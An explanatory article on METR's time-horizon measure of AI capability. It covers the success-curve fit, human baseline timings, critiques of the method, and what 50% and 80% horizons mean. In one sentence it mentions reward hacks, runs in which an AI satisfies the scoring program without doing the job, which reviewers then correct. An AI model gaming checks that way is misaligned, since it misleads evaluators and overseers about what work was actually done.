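# Time Horizon as a Measure of AI Capability: When Task Length Tracks Progress and When It Does Not

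## How a time horizon is calculated

A time horizon measures an AI system's capability by how long human experts need for tasks that the system has a given chance of completing, usually 50%. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled programmer two hours. Its chances are better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) calculated horizons for models going back to 2019 and plotted them against release date.

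That plot has become the best-known measure of AI progress, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated METR's measurements. The horizon was about 2 seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is now about a working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, according to a figure from The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and Faisal reports that they now double about every 3.6 months.

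### Why benchmark scores were not enough

Researchers usually test an AI system with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, and report the percentage it gets right. By early 2025 these percentages were rising fast but were hard to interpret. Models did extremely well on exam questions in mathematics, medicine and law, but on everyday programming projects they often stopped before finishing or kept repeating an action that had already failed. An employer could therefore learn very little from a high exam score about whether a model could do an afternoon's work.

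Kwa and colleagues partly blame how people build benchmarks. Many consist of artificial problems that nobody would pay to have solved. For others, such as Humanity's Last Exam, the designers kept only questions that the best models of the day got wrong. This skews comparisons with people, because the designers didn't similarly remove questions that people got right. Benchmarks also saturate. Within a year or two, the leading models get nearly everything right, and their scores become too similar to tell them apart. No single benchmark could usefully compare GPT-2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model in early 2025, because anything easy enough for the older model was trivial for the newer one. To measure progress over a long period, people had to combine several benchmarks and roughly estimate how much harder each was than the last.

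Measuring tasks by the time people need for them puts a three-second question and a day-long project on one scale. Models can be placed on the same scale according to which tasks they can complete. In METR's paper, Kwa and colleagues credit the idea to Richard Ngo, who proposed in 2023 to describe AI systems by how long people would need to match them. A "one-month AGI" would outperform most knowledgeable humans who had a month of working hours for the task. METR added a procedure for calculating a model's position on this scale.

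### Tasks and runs

The procedure starts with a set of tasks, called the task suite. METR's original suite had 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which took humans between one second and 30 hours. One of the shortest is to pick out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person about 3 seconds. A medium task, at 56 minutes, is to write a Python program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. A long task, at eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor, while keeping all of the program's functions.

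Kwa and colleagues roughly describe what tasks of these lengths involve. Tasks under a minute mostly test whether the AI knows things a software engineer knows. A ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step in a real project, such as configuring a common software package. The shortest tasks that could have economic value on their own take about an hour.

A program scores the result of every task. Some tasks have a right answer, while others yield a graded score, such as how much faster the trading program runs. For graded tasks, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance and counts any score above it as a success. Automatic scoring makes the measurement practical, since testing one model takes about a thousand runs. The suite therefore leaves out work whose quality a program cannot check.

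METR then pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times their attempts. Each task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate if there are no usable timings.

METR then tests the AI. A language model on its own only produces text, so METR puts it inside a scaffold, software that gives the model tools such as a command line and runs it step by step as an agent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks to choose the scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run it on the test tasks, with limits on time and on the amount of text it may produce. They run each task six times (about eight in the original paper) because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on another. Afterwards, reviewers look for reward hacks, meaning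 runs in which the AI satisfied the scoring program without doing the job, and correct the scores. The whole process takes at least a week or two.

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks, TH1.1. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the new suite, and the new values were generally within the error bars of the old ones (METR, 2026).

### The success curve

At this point METR has, for each task, a human time and the share of runs in which the AI succeeded. On average the share falls as the human time rises. The remaining step is to draw a smooth curve through the points, the success curve, and find the human time at which it crosses 50%. The curve has this form:

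$$p = \sigma\left(b \cdot \log_2 \frac{h}{t}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the AI completes the task, $t$ is the task's human time, and $h$ is the AI's 50% time horizon, in the same unit as $t$. The slope $b$ is a positive number that sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. It is one half at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. The base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings from the task's length to the horizon, so it is 1 for a task half as long as the horizon and −2 for a task four times as long. When $t$ equals $h$, the logarithm is zero, so $p$ is 50% whatever the slope.

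For each AI, a computer finds the values of $h$ and $b$ that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and an AI that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a convenient example, although later models have long overtaken it. METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon, the human time at which the curve crosses 80%, was about 25 minutes, according to METR results relayed by tdko, a user of the forum LessWrong. These two figures determine the slope, $b$. For $\sigma(x)$ to equal 0.8, $x$ must be $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386$. A 25-minute task lies $\log_2(137/25) = 2.45$ doublings below the 50% horizon.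 So $b$ is 1.386 divided by 2.45, or about 0.57, and the formula now gives a success rate for a task of any length.

| Human time of task | Doublings below the horizon | Times the slope (0.57) | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 4.10 | 2.34 | 91% |
| 25 minutes | 2.45 | 1.40 | 80% |
| 137 minutes | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −0.81 | −0.46 | 39% |
| 16 hours | −2.81 | −1.60 | 17% |

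(METR's own formulas use natural logarithms, which makes GPT-5's slope about 0.8 and leaves the curve unchanged.)

Notice how gently the numbers fall. Each doubling of a task's length cuts GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%, and nothing special happens at 137 minutes. On this curve the model fails at roughly one in eleven tasks that take a person eight minutes, and succeeds at about one in six that take two working days. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes the figures, loosely describes them as based on the longest task a model can complete. That description fits badly even for the models in the original paper: OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes and completed several tasks of more than four hours. (Whether 50% means that an AI can do half the tasks of a given length, or that it has an even chance at each, is a further question which the curve alone does not settle.)

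### How much the curve depends on the fit

Because the formula has only two adjustable numbers, failures on very short tasks can lengthen a model's measured horizon. The curve is so close to 100% on these tasks that a handful of failures makes the fit much worse. The only way to accommodate them is to flatten the whole curve. For a model near the top of the suite's range, where few long tasks exist to hold the curve down, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. In a note on modelling choices, METR (2026) showed this effect with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. METR changed the model's record to show success on every task of under 15 minutes. The horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

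The same note compares about a dozen ways of fitting the curve. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Using a single slope for all models, instead of estimating one for each, predicted results on task families left out of the fit better than the standard method did. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reproduced that result in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and built further improvements on the shared slope.

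All this is smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. METR estimates that uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means it repeatedly draws random samples of families, tasks and runs from its data and refits the curve to see how much the answer changes. GPT-5's estimated horizon of 137 minutes had a 95% interval of 1 to 4.5 hours, and the interval for its 80% horizon was 8 to 65 minutes. The percentages in the table above are therefore uncertain too, and the 39% for a four-hour task is best read as "somewhat less than half".

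### Horizon and running time

The hours in "a two-hour horizon" are hours of *human* work, used to gauge how hard a task is. The most common misreading is that they measure how long an AI can work on its own. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This is partly because they write code faster and partly because they take fewer steps. An agent often writes a program in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error, and it has fewer things to look up. A model with a two-hour horizon may therefore succeed or fail at a two-hour task in well under two hours.

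An agent can also run for a long time without having a long time horizon. For example, an agent might run unattended for a week, checking a web page every hour and sending a message when the price changes. A person could set up the same check in minutes, so the task doesn't require a long horizon. If a company announces that its agent worked for 30 hours without stopping, that doesn't establish the agent's time horizon, because the announcement leaves out how long a skilled person would have needed to get the same result and how often the agent would succeed on repeated attempts.

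In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) better describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. "Serial" means work done one step after another, as by a single person. However, METR's timings come from people who are new to the problem, so its two-hour tasks are closer to two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer than for someone who has worked on the same code for years.

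### What the number is supposed to measure

In psychological testing, *construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures what people take it to measure. A written driving test can be precise, fair and consistent, yet still be a poor guide to who drives safely. Similarly, a time horizon can be misleading even when the timing, the runs and the fit are all sound. Human time may be a poor guide to what an AI finds difficult, or the tasks may resemble too little of the work people want done.

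METR's method is related to item response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Item response theory ordinarily infers difficulty from the test-takers' results, on a scale with no natural unit. METR instead fixes each task's difficulty in advance, based on how long the task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian call this anchoring to an outside scale the key idea of the plot, and compare it to the Lexile scale for reading ability. The anchor makes the measure readable, but by their account the plot's construct validity then depends crucially on how human time relates to how hard the tasks are for AI systems, judging by which systems succeed. An index without the anchor, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, avoids this dependence and can combine many benchmarks, but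 its scores have no meaning in hours or in anything else outside the index.

This matters because people have drawn very large conclusions from the plot. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who cite it as proof that human-level AI is close, others who cite it as evidence of approaching catastrophe, and chief executives who have changed their companies' strategy in case AI replaces whole departments. The plot measures none of these things directly, but most of the arguments rely on three more modest uses of it: ranking models, measuring the pace of progress, and predicting what work people can hand over to an AI. A time horizon could be valid for one of these uses and useless for another.

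Ranking models is the least demanding use of time horizons, because an error in the human times that doubled every horizon would leave the order unchanged. Ranking does require enough tasks of the right difficulty to separate the models, and the suite has too few at its hardest end. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between models are more reliable than such intervals suggest, since an unusually hard selection of tasks lowers every model's horizon. Still, METR advises against attaching importance to whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last. A few tasks can change a horizon by more than that. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the excluded tasks included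 a few machine-learning problems on which it had done well.

The slope of the trend measures the pace of progress, and it would not change if every horizon were wrong by the same factor. Suppose that every horizon were ten times too long. Ten is a little over three doublings, so at one doubling every seven months, models would reach any given horizon about two years later than estimated, but the doubling time would be the same. This is why Kwa and colleagues express more confidence in the trend than in the horizon of any particular model. Errors whose relative size varies with task length would distort the slope. Most of the longest tasks in the suite have only estimated human times, and if the estimates are too high, progress in recent years will look faster than it was. Measuring the pace also assumes that a doubling means much the same everywhere on the scale, so that going from 3 minutes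 to 6 is comparable to going from 30 hours to 60.

Predicting what work people can delegate to AI matters most to employers, and it requires far more of the measure than the other two uses. The values on the success curve must be accurate and must hold for tasks outside the suite. METR states that a 50% horizon of a given number of hours does not mean that people can delegate all tasks shorter than that. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failures are serious or hard to spot. On GPT-5's curve, that rate corresponds to tasks of little more than a minute, where the data support the formula least. The suite's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score.

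## Human time as the unit of measurement

People can take very different amounts of time on the same task, because they differ in skill and in how well they already know the work. METR's staff once fixed a fault in their own code in 5 minutes, while a contractor took 81 minutes to fix it. An AI with a 50% chance of fixing that fault could therefore have a time horizon of 5 minutes or 81 minutes, depending on whose time is used.

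### Who the baseliners are

METR calls the people it times "baseliners." For the original task suite, it collected more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Kwa and colleagues report that most baseliners attended one of the world's top 100 universities and that they had about five years of relevant experience on average. They work in the same software environment as the AI agents, and METR records their screens and audio so that reviewers can catch cheating.

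Most of the tasks longer than a minute come from HCAST, an earlier METR collection. METR found its HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them 50 to 100 dollars an hour, according to passages of the HCAST paper quoted in Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* (January 2026). Anyone who completed a task also got a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time all baseliners spent on it. Whoever finished fastest got a second bonus of their full hourly rate times the same average.

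METR used different methods at the two ends of the scale. For tasks of under a minute, it timed its own employees in a web application that stops the clock as soon as they answer. The contractors' usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds, which is too much error for a two-second task. For a group of machine-learning research problems, METR fixed the time at eight hours and asked people to get the best score they could. It then used the average score as the threshold for success, so these tasks are eight hours long by definition.

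Tasks in the newer suite typically have about four human attempts each, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and not all of these attempts succeed. In the original suite, people completed 286 of 558 attempts at tasks longer than a minute. More attempts would have helped, but METR had already spent over $150,000 on baselining by the time of its first paper.

### Averaging the successful attempts

METR combines the successful times with a geometric mean, which multiplies the $n$ times together and takes the $n$th root. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. People's times on a task are roughly log-normal, meaning that someone is about as likely to take twice the typical time as half of it, so one very slow person can greatly raise an ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts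 AI success better. Ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer.

Leaving out failed attempts matters more. Suppose five programmers would need 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours to finish a task, which gives a geometric mean of 4 hours. If the two slowest give up after five hours, METR has only the times of 1, 2 and 4 hours, and their geometric mean is 2 hours. METR then lists the task at half its proper length, and an AI with an even chance of completing it gets credit for a two-hour task instead of a four-hour one.

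METR also stopped most attempts at about eight hours. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* explains that, as a result, a task that takes people 1 to 10 hours and one that takes them 1 to 100 hours would end up with about the same measured time, provided someone finished each before the cut-off.

Kwa and colleagues accepted this bias for two reasons. They would have needed far more attempts to estimate how people's chance of success on each task grows with time. Many people also failed because they lacked the right expertise, got bored or were interrupted, and these reasons don't apply to an AI. The pay scheme encouraged baseliners to guess quickly or give up so that they could move on to a task where they expected to earn more. If the two slow programmers in the example had never used the programming language, 2 hours would be a fair figure for an expert, but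 if they had found the problem itself too hard, 4 hours would be fairer. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the measured times are too short for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, using the same method as for the AIs. It was only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task. They think the pay scheme made this figure artificially low. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a reanalysis of METR's data, treats the human failures as real failures and finds the longest tasks on which an AI is more reliable than the baseliners. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period. But if many people gave up because another task paid better, much of this faster growth comes from the pay scheme.

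### Tasks without a usable timing

METR has no valid time measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks in the newer suite, so it uses an expert's estimate instead. METR's staff base these estimates on test runs that didn't follow the strict timing rules and on the measured times of similar tasks. About 60% of such estimates fall within a factor of three of the measured time, according to a figure from METR's Alexander Barry that Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, used in a reanalysis.

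The HCAST contributor saw firsthand how rough an estimate can be. No baseliner completed the contributor's task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

Yet when the contributor dropped every estimated task and recalculated the trend, it hardly changed. One likely reason is that these were mostly hard tasks that every AI failed. If all the models fail a task, the success curve is much the same whether the task is 10 hours long or 18. But models have now started to succeed at such tasks, so errors in the estimated times can now distort the trend. METR has measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

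### Newcomers and maintainers

Most professionals work on projects they already know, while a baseliner starts with no knowledge of the project. METR tested how much this matters on a handful of real issues from the repository for its own time-horizon analysis. It timed the repository's maintainers, as well as contractors who had never seen the code. Maintainers graded the results: 1 for work they could use as it was, 0.75 for work with trivial blemishes, 0.25 for work that needed small changes first, and 0 for work that needed a fundamental rewrite. The AI models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 also tried the issues.

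| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor (grade) | Ratio | Best AI's average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plotting step that crashes with a file error | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 16 | 0.88 |
| A missing reweighting step in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 5.5 | 0 |
| One half of an issue that METR split in two | 5 min | 69 min (1), on a slight variant | 14 | 1 |
| Simple comments to add across ten files | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 18.6 | 0.02 |

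The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and on one issue the result still wasn't usable. Maintainer time was also a poor guide to what the AIs could do. o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, so it should seldom fail at five-minute tasks, but none of the three models completed the ten-file comments in about 30 runs. The AIs' results fitted the contractors' times reasonably well, but the contractors and the models struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools, while the models knew them but had trouble with the wider context of the code.

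These ratios are too large for most of METR's suite. They would turn a two-hour task into 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's time, but METR designed its tasks to need little background, and the experiment compared people on only four small issues. Small jobs also exaggerate the gap. If a newcomer needs an hour to learn the codebase, a five-minute repair takes them 65 minutes, or 13 times as long, but a 20-hour project takes 21 hours. Still, someone who knows the project may finish a "two-hour task" much faster, so handing it to an AI may save them much less time.

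### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

Whether errors in measuring human time distort the measured pace of progress depends on whether they grow with task length. Suppose three models come out seven months apart, with true horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours.

| Release | True horizon | If all human times are three times too long | If the error grows with task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | 3 hours | 1 hour |
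| 7 months later | 2 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| 14 months later | 4 hours | 12 hours | 9 hours |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 7 months | 4.4 months |

In the third column, each horizon is still double the one before, so the line on a logarithmic plot moves up but keeps its slope. In the last column, the human times are accurate at one hour, 1.5 times too long at two hours and 2.25 times too long at four, so the horizon appears to triple every seven months and the line is too steep.

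Both cases fit one formula. If a task with true length $t$ gets a measured length of $c\,t^k$, a true horizon $h$ becomes a measured horizon $h_m$, where

$$\log_2 h_m = \log_2 c + k \log_2 h$$

The constant $c$ shifts the level, and the exponent $k$ multiplies the slope. When $k$ is above 1, long tasks look too long relative to short ones and progress looks too fast; when $k$ is below 1, progress looks too slow. The ranking of the models stays the same either way.

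An error in the doubling time affects forecasts much more than an error in the measured horizon. Kwa and colleagues worked this out for o1, which needed about eight more doublings to reach a horizon of one working month. At a doubling time of 218 days, that would take 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half the measured one, the forecast date would be 0.6 years later, but if the true doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

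METR ran into an error of this kind on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues from open-source projects. Its human times are annotators' guesses at how long an engineer would need after spending a few hours getting to know the code. For issues marked as under 15 minutes, METR used a midpoint of 3.9 minutes. When its baseliners tried four of them, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33. Two issues marked as one to four hours took between two and three hours, close to the assumed 120 minutes. The assumed times were therefore much too low for short tasks but about right for longer ones, which lowered the horizons of weak models most. A 2023 version of GPT-4 got a horizon of 1.2 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, against 8.6 on METR's own tasks, while o1 got 51 minutes against 39. Horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, half the 143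 days that METR's own tasks gave for 2024 models. Kwa and colleagues think the guessed times may explain the difference, although the tasks also differ.

### Witkin's case against the baselines

Witkin argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from METR's graph and that its worst problem is the human baselines. METR did not comment before the essay appeared, but that same month it published a note on the limits of time horizons by Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author. Kwa doesn't mention Witkin but addresses most of the same points.

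Witkin objects that about three successful attempts per task, by people from METR's own circle, cannot represent software engineers in general, let alone humans. Kwa grants that the timings are few but replies that this has little effect on the trend. METR had tested this by multiplying each task's time by a random factor, as large as the differences it saw between real baseliners. The forecast barely changed, because random errors on 170 tasks mostly cancel out. The test answers the objection about the number of timings, at least for the trend, but not the objection about who was recruited. If METR's baseliners are faster or slower than other engineers, they will be so on every task, and those errors won't cancel out. On this point, Kwa says only that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster than METR's baseliners. Witkin is therefore right that METR shouldn't describe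 these as times for "humans" without saying which ones.

Witkin objects even more strongly to the hourly pay, since people who worked more slowly earned more. A baseliner might earn 80 dollars an hour on a task that takes people two hours on average. An extra hour of dawdling would bring in 80 dollars. The bonus for being fastest is 160 dollars, but with three competitors of equal skill it is worth only 40 dollars on average. On these numbers, Witkin is right that dawdling pays. It stops paying if the baseliner has another task waiting, because that task pays the same hourly rate and offers a new bonus for success. Kwa and colleagues did see people abandon tasks to get on to better ones. Kwa's note doesn't discuss hourly pay, so the objection stands. The size of the effect is unknown because METR hasn't published a comparison with baseliners on a fixed fee.

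Witkin's evidence that baseliners lacked context comes from METR itself. Besides the comparison with maintainers, Witkin cites METR's review of 50 recorded attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the recordings, they spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things such as how to set up a network connection. Witkin suggests that an AI credited with a five-hour task may have done what a suitable expert does in one hour. METR accepts the direction of this error, and its page on time horizons states that the human times are probably too long for an expert, because professionals know more about their daily work. Kwa's note also lists context as one way the benchmark differs from real work. The missing context undermines any attempt to read a horizon as hours of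 an experienced employee's work.

Witkin's most important argument is that the errors in the human times probably differ between short and long tasks, which would change the slope of the graph. Very short tasks can't take much less time than was measured, but a specialist might finish a "long" task in a fraction of the measured time. Progress would then be slower than the graph suggests. Many defenders of the graph reply that the doubling time is unaffected if all the times are wrong in the same way. Kwa responds that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even an error that grows with length can't change the doubling time much.

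The arithmetic supports Kwa over the whole period. A 10,000-fold range is 13.3 doublings. If the times are right for the shortest tasks and five times too long for the longest, the true range is 11 doublings, and the doubling time rises from seven months to 8.5. But over a shorter period, the same error can seriously distort the trend. A horizon that appears to grow from 30 minutes to five hours has doubled 3.3 times. If the 30-minute tasks are right and the five-hour tasks really take one hour, it has doubled only once. Kwa reports a similar warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 because most of the longer tasks have no measured times. Witkin's argument is therefore weak against the trend since 2019 but much stronger against claims of a recent acceleration.

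Similar trends on other benchmarks are inconclusive because annotators guessed many of the human times for those benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. Witkin pointed this out in a comment on Transformer, which published the essay.

Finally, Witkin observes that METR's confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human times, and predicts that this uncertainty would be enormous. The intervals do leave it out, because METR's bootstrap resamples tasks and AI runs but treats each task's human time as exact. Kwa's random-noise test suggested that the effect on the trend was small, but it didn't show how much wider each model's interval should be.

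### Counting the uncertainty in human times

Ten months later, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) did that calculation. The reanalysis carries the uncertainty from the small number of attempts, the failed attempts, and the guesswork for tasks that nobody completed through to the horizons and the trend. The confidence intervals for individual models widen by only 14%. Doubling times change by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a doubling time of seven months would stay between about 6.3 and 7.7 months.

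The horizons themselves are less certain. Counting failed attempts as evidence that a task is longer raises them by 28% to 47%, the direction Kwa and colleagues had expected. ErnestScribbler also considered the case where all the human times are wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. That would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. This is much more than the 14% because errors shared by every task don't cancel out.

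ErnestScribbler couldn't test one bias that could change the doubling time. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners. If the people who did the eight-hour tasks work twice as fast as those who did the ten-minute ones, an ordinary baseliner would need 16 hours for the long tasks, and AI has progressed faster than the graph shows. Witkin's specialists would have the opposite effect on the estimate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

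## What a 50% success rate means

The 50% success rate in a time horizon is an average over many tasks and runs. An AI could reach it by always completing half of the tasks and never completing the other half, or by completing every task on half of its attempts.

Two AIs with a two-hour horizon might attempt the same ten tasks, each of which takes a skilled person two hours. A consistent AI would always complete tasks 1 to 5 and always fail tasks 6 to 10. An erratic AI would have a 50% chance of completing each task on every attempt.

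| Tasks completed, out of ten | Consistent AI | Erratic AI (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| In a single attempt at each | 5 | 5 |
| At least once in four attempts | 5 | 9.4 |
| In all four attempts | 5 | 0.6 |

Both AIs have the same horizon, but the erratic one is far better for someone who can recognise a good result and try again, since four attempts at each task get nearly all of them done. The consistent AI fails the same five tasks however often it tries. For someone who can't check the results, the erratic AI is close to useless, while the consistent one is valuable once they learn which five tasks it can do.

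### What repeated runs show

Real models fall between these two extremes. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which are close to its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of these tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This makes a second attempt after a failure much less likely to succeed than the first. Suppose GPT-5 has a 50% chance of completing each task in the mixed third. Half of its first attempts across all the tasks fail, and two-thirds of those failures are on tasks it never completes. After one failure, a second attempt succeeds only one time in six, and after two failures, a third attempt succeeds one time in ten. Even with unlimited attempts, GPT-5 would complete only two-thirds of the tasks.

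Nguyen and Fithian found similar consistency across METR's results for 26 AIs. In 83% of cases, all of an AI's runs on a task ended the same way. If the runs were independent and had the success probabilities given by the curve, this would happen only about 60% of the time. That figure is as high as 60% because many tasks are so far above or below an AI's horizon that it would nearly always fail or pass them. For a task exactly at the horizon, six independent runs would agree only 3% of the time. Because repeated runs mostly end the same way, METR learns more from adding a new task than from running an old one again.

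Another way to place real models between the extremes is to find the task length at which an AI has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. For a consistent AI, that length is the same as its ordinary horizon. An erratic AI would need an 84% chance on each attempt, which on GPT-5's curve means tasks about eight times shorter. According to a calculation by Merlet Echavarría, cited in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), the length for METR's models is on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than their ordinary horizon.

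The mixture varies between benchmarks and between models. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents, counts the tasks that an agent completes at least once in three attempts and those it completes all three times. The first count is two to three times the second. It would be seven times the second for an erratic AI that had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at every task.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs on each of 507 business workflows. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46% of its runs, but it succeeded every time on only 44 workflows and failed every time on only 77. The other three-quarters had mixed results. Part of the contrast with METR's results comes from the larger number of runs. A model with a 95% chance of success on a task will probably pass all 6 runs if it gets 6, but fail at least once if it gets 20.

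The models in the same test also differed in consistency. Kimi-K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of completing a random task twenty times in a row was 18%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, with 58%, but second on twenty in a row, with 47%, so most of its successes were on tasks it could complete almost every time. A 50% horizon ranks models by average success, which can produce a different order from ranking them by reliability.

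### Why METR chose 50%

Kwa and colleagues took the 50% point from item response theory, which describes a test-taker's ability by the difficulty of the questions they have a 50% chance of answering correctly. Ord (2025) points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that 50% is also the easiest level to estimate robustly. The success curve is steepest there, so a small error in the success rate hardly changes the horizon. On GPT-5's curve, an error of one percentage point changes the 50% horizon by about 5%, while mistaking a 98% success rate for 99% would make the 99% horizon 2.4 times too long.

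None of this means that 50% is good enough for any particular job.

### Horizons at 80% and 99%

In METR's original paper, models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The gap is large because the success curve falls so gently. If an AI completed everything up to a certain length and nothing beyond it, the two horizons would be the same. But tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so a model already fails some short tasks and still completes some long ones. (The half-life model, which assumes a constant chance of failure per unit of human time, predicts that the 80% horizon is about three times shorter.)

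The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, doubling every 207 and 204 days respectively. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a gap of about two doublings. Ord therefore reasons that if a model can do tasks of a given length half the time, its successors should be able to do them 80% of the time roughly 14 months later.

However, the 50% and 80% horizons aren't independent measurements, because METR reads both off the same curve. In METR's note on limitations, Kwa calls the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought" and warns that a model can get better at long tasks and still get a *lower* 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the curve. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, but the suite has too few tasks to fit one with many more parameters.

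METR does not publish 99% horizons. Kwa estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, and METR's whole suite has only 228. Even with 300 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 99% would fail only about three, and could easily fail one or six by chance. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If mistakes in the instructions or scoring made 2% of them impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. METR adds that the tasks would need to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time.

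Extending the fitted curve to 99% is unreliable because the result depends on which curve one extends. METR's curve gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds, while the half-life model gives it two minutes, though Ord found that the two kinds of curve fit METR's original data about equally well. METR expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two trends are so close. That is reasonable, but nobody has the data to test it.

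### Are the 80% horizons ten times too long?

The statistical dispute over the 80% horizon began in February 2026, when Jonas Moss argued in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's estimates of it were roughly ten times too high. Moss reanalysed METR's data with an item response model in which longer tasks are harder on average, but any task can be harder or easier than its length suggests. This variation was very large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times longer.

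Because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty, an "80% horizon" could mean two things. The *typical* horizon is the length at which an AI has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty. The *marginal* horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a random task of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance at an average task of some length, 33% at a hard one and 97% at an easy one. Its average over the three is 70%, so the tasks must be shorter for the average to reach 80%. At the 50% level, the losses and gains cancel out and the two horizons are equal.

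For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's figure was 15 minutes, which Moss took to be a typical horizon. Moss argued that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, because people want to know how an AI will do on whatever task comes up.

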